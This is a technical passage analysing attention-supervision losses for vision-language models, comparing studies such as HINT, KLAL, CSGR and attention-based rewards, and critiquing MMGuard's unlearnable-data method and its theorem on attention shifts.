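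$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = a_j - u_j ,$$

the actual attention minus the desired attention. For (0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5) the gradient is (−0.4, −0.4, 0.3, 0.5). Gradient descent moves the scores in the opposite direction, so both targets rise, and the token with 0.5 falls faster than the one with 0.3. The strongest competitor always gets the largest push down, and in many heads that will be a sink.

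The loss can also lower a target's score. If the first target gets 0.8 of the attention and the second gets 0.1, the gradient for the first is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, so its score falls until the two are equal.

A head can't set its scores freely, because they come from the dot products of its query and keys. Following the gradient back to the query of source *i* gives

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial q_i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \left( \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} k_r - \sum_j a_j k_j \right) .$$

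The query moves towards the average key of the targets and away from the average key of everything the head currently attends to. Khosla and colleagues derive the same pull and push for image vectors, and it is a better reason than the algebra to call the loss contrastive. They scale all their vectors to length one, but queries and keys in the standard attention formula can have any length. A model may therefore also lower the loss by making queries and keys longer, which sharpens the attention without changing any directions.

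The value vectors don't appear in these formulas, because a layer's attention weights don't depend on that layer's values. So the loss can move a head's attention to the bus without improving the information the head takes from it.

### Averaging the heads first

With *H* heads, the loss contains the log of an average, and the gradient for one head depends on what the others are doing. Let $\rho_j^h$ be head *h*'s share of all the attention that token *j* receives, and let $w_h$ be the average of these shares over the targets:

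$$\rho_j^h = \frac{a_j^h}{\sum_g a_j^g}, \qquad w_h = \sum_{r \in R} u_r \rho_r^h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j^h} = w_h a_j^h - u_j \rho_j^h .$$

With one head, both shares are 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. With a single target *r*, the upward push on head *h*'s score for it is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_r^h} = \frac{a_r^h\,(1 - a_r^h)}{\sum_g a_r^g} .$$

Heads that already attend to the target therefore get most of the push. The push is largest for a head that gives the target half of its attention, and it is zero for a head that gives the target none or all of its attention. If we instead compute a loss for each head and average the losses, the push becomes $(1-a_r^h)/H$. The table compares the two methods for a pair of heads.

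| Order | Push on a head with 0.30 on the target | Push on a head with 0.01 on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Average the attention, then compute the loss | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Compute the loss for each head, then average | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In the first order, the head that already attends to the target gets 21 times the push of the head that doesn't, while in the second, the head that doesn't attend to it gets more.

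One head can also remove much of the loss on its own. If one of a layer's 32 heads puts all its attention evenly on *R*, each target has an averaged weight of at least $1/(32|R|)$, so the loss can't exceed log 32, or about 3.47, whatever the other 31 heads do. With only one target, and the other heads each giving it a weight of 0.0001, the loss is 3.46 if the attention is averaged across heads first, but 8.92 if each head's loss is computed separately and the 32 losses are then averaged.

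Averaging attention across heads before computing the loss seems safer to me. Only a few heads locate objects, and many others put their attention on sink tokens when their output isn't needed, so forcing all 32 to attend to the bus would disrupt heads that serve other functions. The drawback is that we can't tell from a falling loss how many heads have changed.

There is little direct evidence on how best to apply the loss across attention heads. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to count the intersections of two lines, with an attention loss that targets the patches where the lines cross. Accuracy was 70.2% when they averaged the heads first and 67.3% when they supervised each head separately. Their split leaves about 240 of the 1,200 images for testing, so the difference is about seven images. Supervising only the five heads that attended most to the image and the target patches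 gave 64.8%.

How a gradient would divide among the heads doesn't matter when their averaged attention is a fixed target, because the loss doesn't train the heads. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, for example, speeds up long prompts with a small component, the indexer, that selects which 2,048 earlier tokens each position attends to. According to *IndexCache* (2026), training begins by freezing the rest of the model and using a KL divergence to train the indexer to match each layer's combined attention. *LatentIndex* (2026) trains its indexers in a similar way, on the average of 16 heads.

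### Averages over sources and layers

Zhao and colleagues also average over the source positions before they take the log, so one answer token that attends to *R* can limit the loss even if the others don't, just as one head can. For example, the answer "The bus in the picture is red." has eight tokens. If one position puts all its attention evenly on *R*, the loss can't exceed log 8, or 2.08. This may be what we want, since only one of those positions predicts the color. In *Attend to Evidence*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead compute a loss for each response token and then average, using at most 64 tokens per response to save memory. Their loss therefore pushes every sampled token to attend to the evidence, including the one that predicts "the".

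The loss averages attention over heads before computing the divergence, but it computes a separate divergence for each layer and then averages the results. Suppose the attention mass on *R* is 0.5 in one layer and 0.005 in another, spread evenly over *R* in both. The two losses are 0.69 and 5.30, with an average of 3.00. Averaging the attention first would have given 1.38. A layer that puts little attention on the targets therefore raises the loss a lot, even if another layer has already gathered all the information used in the answer.

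The choice of layers in $\mathcal{K}$ therefore matters, but the best choice differs between studies. In the line-counting test, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki did best with all layers (70.2%), ahead of the last layer alone (65.4%) and layers 13 to 16 (63.0%). Hu and colleagues supervised a single layer of Qwen3-VL-4B and did best with one about two thirds of the way up, which averaged 81.8 over three benchmarks. A layer halfway up averaged 80.4, one a quarter of the way up 78.6, and the last layer 78.1. They didn't test all layers together. Zhao and colleagues got the strongest effect from shallow layers, but they were changing data, and a change in an early layer can affect everything after it.

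### The opposite order, and mass alone

Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence produces a different loss. $D_{KL}(a \parallel U_R)$ is infinite if any attention falls outside *R*, where $U_R$ is zero, so this order needs a target without zeros. Hu and colleagues make one by placing a smooth bump over each evidence box and mixing in a uniform distribution over the whole image with a weight of 10%. The table uses the same 10% mixture for the four-token example, with the first two tokens as targets.

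| Attention | Mass on *R* | −log(mass) | $D_{KL}(U_R \parallel a)$ | Opposite order, smoothed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.93 |
| 0.19, 0.01, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.64 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The two orders differ most clearly in the third row, where nearly all the attention is on one target and the other gets 0.01. Zhao and colleagues' order scores this about as badly as the first row, where 80% of the attention misses the targets. The opposite order penalizes it much less, because it weights each token by the attention that token receives, and a neglected target receives hardly any. Roughly, Zhao and colleagues' order makes the model cover every target, while the opposite order keeps it from attending to non-target tokens.

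In practice the order seems to matter less than the shape of the target. When Hu and colleagues switched from the model-first to the target-first order, their average fell from 81.8 to 81.0. It fell to 79.8 when they removed the uniform background and to 79.3 when they replaced the smooth bump with a hard-edged box.

A KL divergence isn't always the best choice either. *Attention Grounded Enhancement for Visual Document Retrieval* (2025) compares three ways of training a document search model to match the attention of a vision-language model. KL did worst and cosine similarity, which depends mostly on the largest entries, did best. The paper attributes this to KL making the model fit irrelevant patches too. This matters more when the target is another model's noisy attention than when the target comes from a box around the right object.

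Dropping the evenness term leaves −log *m*, a loss on mass alone. This is the other multi-positive loss that Khosla and colleagues considered, which averages over positives inside the log instead of outside it. Because the log is concave, the inside version never exceeds the outside one, and the gap between them is the evenness term. Their gradients differ more than this gap suggests. For a target, the mass-only gradient is $a_r - a_r/m$, so the loss pushes each target in proportion to the attention it already has.

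| Loss | Push on the target with 0.19 | Push on the target with 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $D_{KL}(U_R \parallel a)$ | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| −log(mass) | 0.76 | 0.04 |

The KL loss narrows the gap in attention between targets, while the mass-only loss widens it. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the outside version reached 78.7% accuracy and the inside version 67.4%. That test used image vectors, but Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem with attention in *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation*. When they penalised the attention outside the signer's hands and face, $1 - m$, attention in the supervised layers collapsed onto a few tokens. The BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with a reference translation in runs of up to four words, was 8.06 without any attention loss, 7.81 with this penalty and 8.69 with a KL loss towards a soft target.

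Their soft target favors hands and face only moderately. It is a softmax over a map with values between 0 and 1, divided by a temperature of 0.5, so a patch fully on a hand gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of a background patch. If a quarter of the 64 patches in a frame show hands or face, the target still puts 29% of the attention on the background.

Using attention mass alone is less of a problem when *R* is the whole image and the aim is only to raise its share of attention. *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision* (2026) uses such a loss and takes the log for each head separately, so a head that gives the image little attention adds a large loss even if other heads give it a lot. A second term lowers attention to the system prompt by minimizing the log of that attention. This log would fall without limit as the attention approached zero, so the formula adds a small constant inside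 it.

Unlike Zhao and colleagues' loss, the three losses that target regions of a picture (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's and those of the two teams led by Hu) rescale attention to add up to 1 within the image, or within each video frame, before computing the divergence. The only negatives are therefore other patches. These losses have zero gradient with respect to every text token's score, so they don't directly reduce attention to sinks in the system prompt or to question tokens that carry the color. They also can't directly raise the image's total share of attention, although changing a query to raise its scores for some patches will usually change its scores for text as well.

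### Pushing attention away

Zhao and colleagues have a second loss, which has no target set. It compares the attention for an altered input, *a*, with the attention for the clean original, *c*, and falls as the two move apart:

$$\ell_{\text{away}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{K}} D_{KL}\left(c^{(l)} \parallel a^{(l)}\right) .$$

With *c* frozen, the optimizer can change only the attention for the altered input. For a single head, the gradient is $c_j - a_j$, the earlier formula with its sign reversed. Training therefore increases attention to tokens that already get more than in the clean run and decreases it for tokens that get less.

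When the two distributions are equal, the loss is at its maximum of zero and this gradient is zero, whether or not the heads are averaged. An optimizer that started from an exact copy of the clean attention would get no direction from this term. Any small difference is enough to start the optimizer moving, and inserting text into the prompt normally creates one.

After that, the loss doesn't specify where the attention should go, only that it should move away from where it was before. The loss also has no lower limit. Suppose the clean attention is split evenly between the bus and everything else. If the altered input lowers the attention on the bus to 0.01, the loss is −1.61. Lowering it further to 0.0001 moves less than one percent of the total attention but lowers the loss to −3.91.

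As a result, a small change in attention can lower the loss a lot. If a token with 5% of the clean attention drops to one ten-billionth, and the others share the 5% in proportion, the loss falls by about 0.95. An inserted token would have to take 61% of the attention from all the others to have the same effect. We therefore can't tell from a very negative loss whether the model's attention has moved to something quite different or has merely left one minor token.

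Wiegreffe and Pinter's imitating model, from the debate about attention as explanation, had a similar term in its loss but with the altered attention first, $-D_{KL}(a \parallel c)$. In this order, the term has a lower limit as long as every clean weight is positive. The limit is $\log c_{\min}$, where $c_{\min}$ is the smallest clean weight, and the model reaches it by putting all its attention on the token with that weight.

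Averaging over heads makes the missing limit in Zhao and colleagues' version harder to exploit. A token's average weight approaches zero only if its weight approaches zero in every head and at every source position. In a layer with 32 heads and one source, if one head gives the bus a weight of 0.32, the average is at least 0.01, even if the other heads give it none.

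## Does training attention onto the right image regions improve answers?

An attention loss can make a model attend to the bus without necessarily improving its answers about it. Researchers began testing whether such training helps well before current vision-language models existed, and a check from 2020 is still a good standard for judging newer results.

### Regions marked by people

In 2019, models chose an answer from a fixed list. UpDn, a common model, detected objects in the image, gave each an attention weight based on the question, and passed the weighted average of their features to a few final layers. These models relied heavily on language priors, meaning they favored answers that were common for similar questions in training. The VQA-CP benchmark exposes this by changing which answers are common between training and test. For example, the most common answer to "What sport is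 this?" might be tennis in training and volleyball in the test.

In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) used maps of the regions people sharpened in a blurred picture to answer a question about it. The maps covered about 6% of the data. Training UpDn's attention weights to rank objects as the maps did barely changed accuracy on VQA-CP, which was 39.4% with the maps and 39.5% without them. HINT, which applies the same ranking loss to gradients instead, reached 46.7%. These gradients measure how strongly the correct answer's score responds to each object.

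They argue that later layers may not use the output of the attention step, whereas the gradient depends on every layer. When they hid objects one at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the attention weights and 0.48 with the gradients.

A wrong answer can also depend on the right region. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) gives the example of a model that focused on the banana a man was eating but answered "hot dog", which was far more common in the training data. The paper's method, SCR, makes the correct answer more sensitive to the key object and penalizes higher-ranked wrong answers for being sensitive to it. Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.7% to 49.5%.

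Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated both methods with the wrong regions. In one version they inverted the human scores, so the least relevant objects counted as the most important. In two others they used random scores. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CP.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
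| Based on human annotations | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, new in every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The regions made no difference. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra losses helped by making the model rely less on its language priors. In VQA-CP, "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test, so anything that makes the model answer "no" less often raises the score. HINT raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, but accuracy on questions whose answer was neither yes, no nor a number rose only from 47.2% to 47.5%. A model trained without any regions, using a loss that pushed the scores of all possible answers to zero on 1% of the data, reached 48.9% overall.

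On the standard version of the benchmark, where the common answers are the same in training and test, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a small gain on this version, but they also trained on questions without human attention maps.

In HINT, the choice of regions had some effect on what the model was sensitive to, but not on its accuracy. The correlation between the model's gradients and the human maps rose from 0.01 to 0.10 with the right regions, and was slightly negative with the inverted ones.

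These experiments show that an attention loss has to be compared both with ordinary training and with the same loss applied to the wrong regions. They don't show that attention losses fail in current models, because they supervised gradients and used small models.

### The KL attention loss

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki call their method the KL attention loss (KLAL). For each training example, they build a target map over the image patches by marking the relevant patches with 1 and the others with 0, smoothing the map so that neighboring patches also get some weight, and rescaling it to sum to 1.

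The marked patches depend on the task, and existing information is enough to find them. When the task is to count the crossings of two lines, the marked patches are where the lines cross, which the program that drew them computes. When the task is to decide whether a line connects two labeled boxes, they are the patches along the line. For photographs with a point annotated on the object, the marked patch is the one under the point. If the annotation is a box, the marked patches follow a line through the middle of the box, vertical for tall boxes and horizontal for wide ones.

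The training objective is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{next token}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{l=1}^{N} D_{KL}\left(P \parallel q^{(l)}\right),$$

where $P$ is the target map, $N$ the number of layers and $q^{(l)}$ the last answer token's attention in layer $l$, rescaled within the image and averaged over heads. With $\lambda = 1$, both losses have equal weight. They kept the image encoder frozen and trained the projection and small add-ons to the language model.

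The fair comparison is with fine-tuning on the same examples using the next-token loss alone.

| Model and task | Before training | Next-token loss | Next-token loss and KLAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, line intersections | 47.62% | 62.64% | 70.23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, line tracing | 49.62% | 53.82% | 62.21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, grid pointing | 6.12% | 28.57% | 44.90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, pointing in photographs | 16.79% | 26.28% | 35.77% |
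| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RefCOCO validation | 90.05% | 90.65% | 91.45% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, line intersections | 27.91% | 49.11% | 55.68% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, line tracing | 50.00% | 46.76% | 53.52% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, grid pointing | 10.42% | 20.41% | 40.82% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, pointing in photographs | 5.84% | 9.49% | 16.52% |

In grid pointing, the model gives the coordinates of a red cell in a 24 × 24 grid, and any answer within three cells counts as correct. In RefCOCO, the model predicts a box around the object that a phrase describes.

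KLAL did better than ordinary fine-tuning in every row, and on line intersections it did so at every loss weight from 0.25 to 1.5. The overall pattern is therefore probably not due to chance, but individual gains are uncertain because the tests are small. Qwen's three scores on grid pointing are multiples of 1/49, which suggests that the test had only 49 images. The 16-point gain would then come from eight images.

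The gain on RefCOCO is less than one point, in a model that was already right nine times out of ten. On line tracing, a balanced yes-or-no task, LLaVA does barely better than guessing even with KLAL.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also trained Qwen on one pointing task and tested it on the other. After training on photographs, its accuracy on the grid was 11.2% with the next-token loss and 19.3% with KLAL. After training on the grid, its accuracy on photographs was 16.1% with the next-token loss and 22.0% with KLAL, compared with 16.8% before training. So KLAL's benefit isn't confined to one kind of picture. But both tasks require coordinates in the same format, and these tests don't measure whether learning to point also helps with counting or reading.

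### What changed in the attention

On line intersections, both models paid less attention to the average target patch than to the average image patch, before training and after ordinary fine-tuning. Only KLAL raised attention on target patches above the image average.

The result for ordinary fine-tuning is a problem for the paper's main argument. Qwen gained 15 points from the next-token loss, even though its last answer token still attended less to the crossings than to an average patch. So a large improvement did not require that token to attend directly to the crossings. The question tokens may have collected the information instead, or the relevant attention may have occurred one position earlier, where the model predicts the answer.

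*ChronoVision* (2026) supervises attention from an earlier position. The model first writes a short cue about where to look, and the loss applies to attention from the cue's tokens in one intermediate layer. The loss is the negative log of the share of image attention that falls inside an annotated box. Because the cue comes before the answer, a change in its attention can still affect the answer.

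Unlike the loss in *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision*, KLAL can't directly raise the image's total share of attention, because it only moves attention between patches. That share was low before training. The last answer token's attention to the image, averaged over layers, was 10.9% of its total in LLaVA and 2.3% in Qwen.

### Using the region, or learning from extra labels?

KLAL may improve answers because the model uses the region it attends to. It may also help because the target maps contain information that the answers don't. For example, the answer to a line-intersection question is a number such as 3, while the map shows where all three crossings are. Almost any training method that supplied those locations might improve counting.

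This second explanation works less well for grid pointing, which has the largest gains in the table, because the answer already gives the location that the map shows. However, the smoothed map also gives some weight to neighboring patches, while the next-token loss ignores that column 13 is closer to column 12 than column 2 is. The weight on neighboring patches could help in a test that accepts near misses, whether or not the model later uses its attention to find the cell.

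The gains in 2020 came from models forgetting the language prior. That is unlikely to explain the gains here, because the training and test answers follow the same distribution. Reduced overfitting could explain them, since the line-intersection task has only about 960 training images and an extra loss can reduce overfitting on a set that small. Testing these two explanations would require different controls.

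| Control | What we would learn |
|---|---|
| Give each training image the target map of another image with the same answer | If the gain remains, the correct locations don't matter. |
| Train the model to write the locations as text, without an attention loss | If the gain is as large, the extra labels explain it. |
| After training, block attention to the target patches, and separately to equally many other patches | If only the first block hurts accuracy, the model uses the attention that KLAL trained. |

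Shuffled maps alone would not show whether the correct labels or the correct attention target improved the answers, because shuffling removes both. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki varied the layers, heads and loss weight, but did not report any of these controls.

### The same loss with different regions

Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, ran a test closer to the 2020 one on a current model. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on questions from NaturalBench, using one attention loss and four sources of region labels. Three of the sources are models (VisCoT, Qwen3-VL-235B and Molmo2) that were asked to draw a box around the relevant area.

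The fourth source is the paper's own method, CSGR, which finds regions by altering the image. A segmentation model divides the image into objects, and an image generator repaints them in ways meant to make the correct answer false. Two large Qwen models then answer the question about each altered image. CSGR keeps the regions whose repainting makes both models less likely to give the original correct answer. It found such regions for 2,019 of 5,000 examples.

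The table gives accuracy, averaged over three training runs, on new NaturalBench images and on BLINK, a benchmark of basic visual tasks. The overlap column compares each source with masks that people drew for 50 examples (1 means identical).

| Source of regions | Overlap with human masks | NaturalBench | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention loss | | 82.3% | 68.3% |
| VisCoT | 0.20 | 80.8% | 65.8% |
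| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.38 | 81.0% | 66.7% |
| Molmo2 | 0.63 | 83.0% | 69.2% |
| CSGR | 0.74 | 85.8% | 70.8% |

The choice of region matters, unlike in 2020. Two plausible sources of regions made the model worse than it was without an attention loss. Accuracy rises with the overlap in both columns. On two other benchmarks, MMVP and POPE, no source changed accuracy by more than one point.

The comparison has no random regions, and the sources differ in more than location. CSGR gives detailed masks while the others give boxes, and a box usually includes some background. The loss is the sum of squared differences between the attention weights and a mask of ones and zeros. With $|R|$ marked patches and an attention mass of $m$ on them, this is

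$$\sum_j (a_j - M_j)^2 = |R| - 2m + \sum_j a_j^2 .$$

The first term is usually by far the largest, but it is constant, so it has no effect on training. Jojic and colleagues initially set the weight of the loss so that its total was about a quarter of the answer loss. For a larger region, that rule gives a smaller weight and so a weaker pull on attention. They then tuned the weight for each source, which may have corrected for this.

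They also tested two other uses of the same labels. In the first, the model writes a bounding box and then receives an enlarged crop of that area. In the second, the model is trained to produce internal vectors that match the region's image tokens. With CSGR labels, these methods gained 1.1 and 0.2 points on NaturalBench, compared with 3.5 for the attention loss. This is some evidence that how the labels are used matters, though the three methods started from different models.

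CSGR doesn't always select the regions a person would choose. For a question about whether an object casts a shadow, it may select the object and leave out the shadow. For counting questions, it may select the background, because the generator can add objects there.

### Rewarding attention

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it writes instead of showing it the correct text. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. *FOCUS* (2026) uses GRPO after fine-tuning with an attention loss on boxes. The attention loss emphasizes the right area but doesn't ensure that the model writes an accurate box in its answer, so the GRPO reward depends on how well the written box overlaps the correct one.

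Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Really See It*, reward the attention itself. Let $x$ be the average attention on a patch in the annotated region divided by the average on any image patch. Apart from a small constant for stability, their reward is

$$r = \tanh(\log x) = \frac{x^2 - 1}{x^2 + 1} .$$

If patches on the bus get twice the average attention, the reward is 0.6. As with KLAL, the image's total share of attention cancels out of the reward. The reward is computed in the last layer, and only at the 30% of tokens where the model was least certain what to write.

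A reward changes attention less directly than a loss does, because in standard GRPO no gradient flows from the reward into the attention weights. Training instead makes the model more likely to produce text that it generated while attending to the right region, and the model might get a higher reward just by mentioning the object more often.

The table gives the average score over nine benchmarks. All the trained models also received a reward for the correct format.

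| Reward | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.6 | 50.5 |
| Correct answers | 60.9 | 53.3 |
| Attention to the region | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| Both | 64.3 | 54.1 |

Qwen improved more with the attention reward, which ignored whether answers were correct, than with a reward based only on correctness. For InternVL, the two rewards worked almost equally well. Qwen's largest gain from the attention reward was on We-Math, a set of math problems with diagrams, where its score rose from 52.6 to 64.8 even though the training data contained no math. Ou and colleagues think the model learned to read diagrams better and could then use mathematical skills it already had.

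That may be right, but their ablations don't vary the region. Rewarding attention to a random region would show whether the location matters or whether the training mainly changed how the model writes its responses. The choice of tokens clearly matters, since Qwen averaged only 60.5 when they rewarded attention at every token.

They also reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the relevant regions while it answered 100 questions. Accuracy fell from 14% to 3% when they removed this attention completely. This suggests that the model needed those regions, though the evidence would be stronger if reducing attention to other regions by the same amount lowered accuracy less.

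### Training attention without region labels

Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, don't specify where the model should attend. They record the attention from each response token to all earlier tokens, text included, in the last layer. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{attention}} = \text{average over } t \text{ of } A_t \, D\left(p_t \parallel p_t^{\text{old}}\right),$$

where $p_t^{\text{old}}$ is the attention distribution when the model wrote the response, $p_t$ is the current one, and $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that has an upper limit. The advantage $A_t$ is positive for responses with above-average rewards and negative for the rest. Training therefore keeps attention close to the patterns behind good responses and moves it away from those behind bad ones.

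The gradient of this loss is zero when the two distributions are equal, as with Zhao and colleagues' loss for pushing attention away. This loss can therefore only resist or amplify changes that the ordinary GRPO loss has started.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method beat GRPO on all eight image benchmarks and six of seven video benchmarks. Part of this advantage comes from avoiding drops in score that occurred with GRPO. On V*, which tests small details, the model scored 70.7 before reinforcement learning, 68.6 after GRPO and 73.3 with the attention loss. On VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people, the corresponding scores were 71.2, 67.9 and 71.7, so avoiding the drop accounts for nearly all of the advantage there. A useful control would penalize all changes in attention equally, regardless of reward, to measure how much of the benefit comes from stability alone.

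*VAttnPO* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to decide which tokens get credit for a good response. It gives a frozen copy of the model the correct answer and records which image patches the copy attends to while processing it. It then compares this reference with the image attention at each token of the model's own responses. GRPO normally gives every token in a response the same credit. *VAttnPO* gives more credit to tokens whose attention resembles the reference and less to the others, while keeping the response's average credit the same. If a response earns a below-average reward, the tokens whose attention resembles the reference get less of the blame.

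The training objective has no term that requires the model to match the reference. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 69.8 over six image benchmarks before training, 71.0 with GRPO and 73.5 with this method.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the reference contains real information about location. Across 1,429 responses, attention was further from the reference in wrong responses than in right ones. This difference almost disappeared when they shuffled the reference's patches, which keeps its values but puts them in the wrong places. KLAL lacks this kind of control, but the control tests the reference itself, not the effect of training on it. To show that the accuracy gain depends on location, researchers would have to train a second model with the shuffled reference and compare the two.

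## Can altered training data redirect attention?

People who publish photographs and text online can alter their data before publishing it, though they can't add an attention loss to someone else's training run. Zhao and colleagues built MMGuard, which adds faint noise to an owner's images and a few words to the accompanying text so that a model fine-tuned on them without permission learns less. It is also designed to change where the model attends during fine-tuning.

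### Making an example too easy to learn from

MMGuard builds on *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), which protected images from classifiers and included a case study on face recognition. The earlier method adds error-minimizing noise, which makes the training example easier, whereas most methods that add noise to images are meant to make a model fail.

Suppose a model gives "red" a probability of 0.25 for our photograph of the bus. The next-token loss pushes up the score of the correct word with a strength of one minus its probability, here 0.75. If the noise has already raised the probability to 0.99, the push is only 0.01, and the model learns almost nothing about buses from the example. Because the noise helps to predict the answer throughout the protected data, the model may also learn to use it as a shortcut, a pattern that lowers the training loss but is missing from ordinary photographs.

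Because the noise has to keep working while the model changes, Zhao and colleagues alternate between fine-tuning a model of their own, the surrogate, on the protected data for a few steps and adjusting the noise and the words to lower the surrogate's loss further. Their tests suggest that fine-tuning the surrogate is essential. They measured protection by how poorly models fine-tuned on the protected data scored on six sets of questions. These models averaged about 73% when the surrogate was not fine-tuned and about 65% when it was fine-tuned for a single step.

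By default, no pixel value changes by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the inserted text has at most five tokens. The correct answers don't change. The inserted text is easier to notice than the pixel changes. It lowered the average rating for how natural the text sounds from 2.86 to about 2.0 on a three-point scale. The raters were three members of the research team and three language models.

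Fine-tuning reaches a lower loss on the protected data than on clean data. On MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions that require the image to answer, the loss fell below 0.001 on protected data and to about 0.01 on clean data. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 99.9% and 99.0% for the correct token, so the models had nearly memorized the clean examples too. A low final loss is therefore weak evidence that a model learned a shortcut.

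Vision-language models are a harder case than image classifiers. *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) describes an extension of the method to models like CLIP, which learn to match images with captions, but warns that it may be less effective on larger models such as LLaVA because of their size and more extensive training. *TextCloak* (2026) applies the idea to language models fine-tuned on text alone. For data with both images and text, Zhao and colleagues argue that altering both is not enough, because the model has already learned how images, questions and answers relate. Their attention objectives are meant to disrupt those connections.

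### The two objectives

The first objective, called bridge path hijack, adds up three attention-mass losses. One draws the answer tokens' attention to the inserted words, another draws it to the patches with the most noise, and the third draws the inserted words' attention to those patches. The second objective, called contrastive routing shift, is the push-away loss from the section on attention losses, which only moves the answer tokens' attention away from its clean pattern. I will call these objectives the bridge objective and the shift objective.

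Both act on the surrogate while the owner prepares the data, and their gradients change pixels and words rather than the surrogate's parameters. The person who later fine-tunes a model on the data uses the ordinary next-token loss, so any change in that model's attention must come from the data alone.

Two of the bridge objective's losses can't both be near zero, which limits what the paper's theorem can guarantee. If the answer tokens give attention mass $m_1$ to the inserted words and $m_2$ to the noisy patches, the two losses are at least $-\log m_1$ and $-\log m_2$. Since $m_1 + m_2$ can't exceed 1, the losses sum to at least $2 \log 2$, or about 1.39, and can reach that minimum only when $m_1 = m_2 = 1/2$. Lowering the loss for the words to 0.1 would leave at most 0.095 of the attention for the patches, whose loss would then be at least 2.35.

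### Theorem 1

Let *R* be either the inserted words or the noisy patches. Suppose that a fine-tuned model has an attention-mass loss of at most $\eta$ from the answer tokens to *R* on a protected example, and that *R* is empty on the clean version. Theorem 1 then states that

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{K}} \text{TV}\left(a^{(l)}, c^{(l)}\right) \ge 1 - \sqrt{\eta/2},$$

where $a^{(l)}$ and $c^{(l)}$ are the head-averaged attention of the answer tokens in layer *l* on the protected and the clean example, TV is the total variation distance, and $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of layers in the loss.

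The proof starts from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance between two distributions by the square root of half their KL divergence. A small loss therefore keeps the attention close to the uniform distribution on *R*. Since that distribution puts all its mass on *R*, the actual attention must put at least $1 - \sqrt{\eta/2}$ there. *R* has no mass on the clean example, so the model must redistribute at least that much.

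If the last step of the proof uses the tighter mass bound given earlier instead of Pinsker's inequality, the shift is at least $e^{-\eta}$. At $\eta = 0.1$ this is 0.905, compared with 0.776 from the theorem. When the two answer losses are at their joint minimum of 0.69 each, the tighter bound is 0.50 for each target, compared with 0.41 from the theorem.

These guarantees apply only if the loss gets that low. A loss of 0.1 for the inserted words would mean that answer tokens give about five words more than 90% of their attention, averaged over heads. Many heads put much of their attention on sinks, so this is hard to achieve, and the unauthorized fine-tuning does not directly train for it. The guarantees also cover only the layers in $\mathcal{K}$, which ranged from the first layer alone to the first seven in the experiments.

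### The patches are still there

The theorem's premise holds for the inserted words, because an ordinary test question doesn't contain them. The premise is much more doubtful for the patches. A clean photograph has no noise, but it still has the patches of sky that the noise covered in the protected version, and the model can attend to them.

The proof avoids this problem by counting no patch as noisy when the noise is zero. But the paper's selection rule ranks all patches by average noise, breaks ties in a fixed order and selects a fixed share from the top. With zero noise, all patches tie, and the rule would still select that share. Defining the set as empty in this case would fix the definition, but the photograph would still contain sky.

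Suppose a model spreads 0.95 of its attention evenly over the noisy sky patches and attends to the clean photograph in exactly the same way, which could happen if those patches were already sinks. The loss is 0.05, so the theorem implies a shift of at least 0.84. But if we compare the two distributions patch by patch, the shift is zero. The results differ because the theorem treats the noisy sky and the clean sky as different targets.

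### A shift in attention is not a loss of accuracy

Even where the theorem holds, it bounds only the change in attention. Take a head that gives the inserted words 0.90 of its attention, the bus 0.06 and everything else 0.04. If we remove the words and the other scores stay the same, the softmax gives the bus 0.60 and everything else 0.40. This shifts 0.90 of the attention and gives the bus ten times as much as before.

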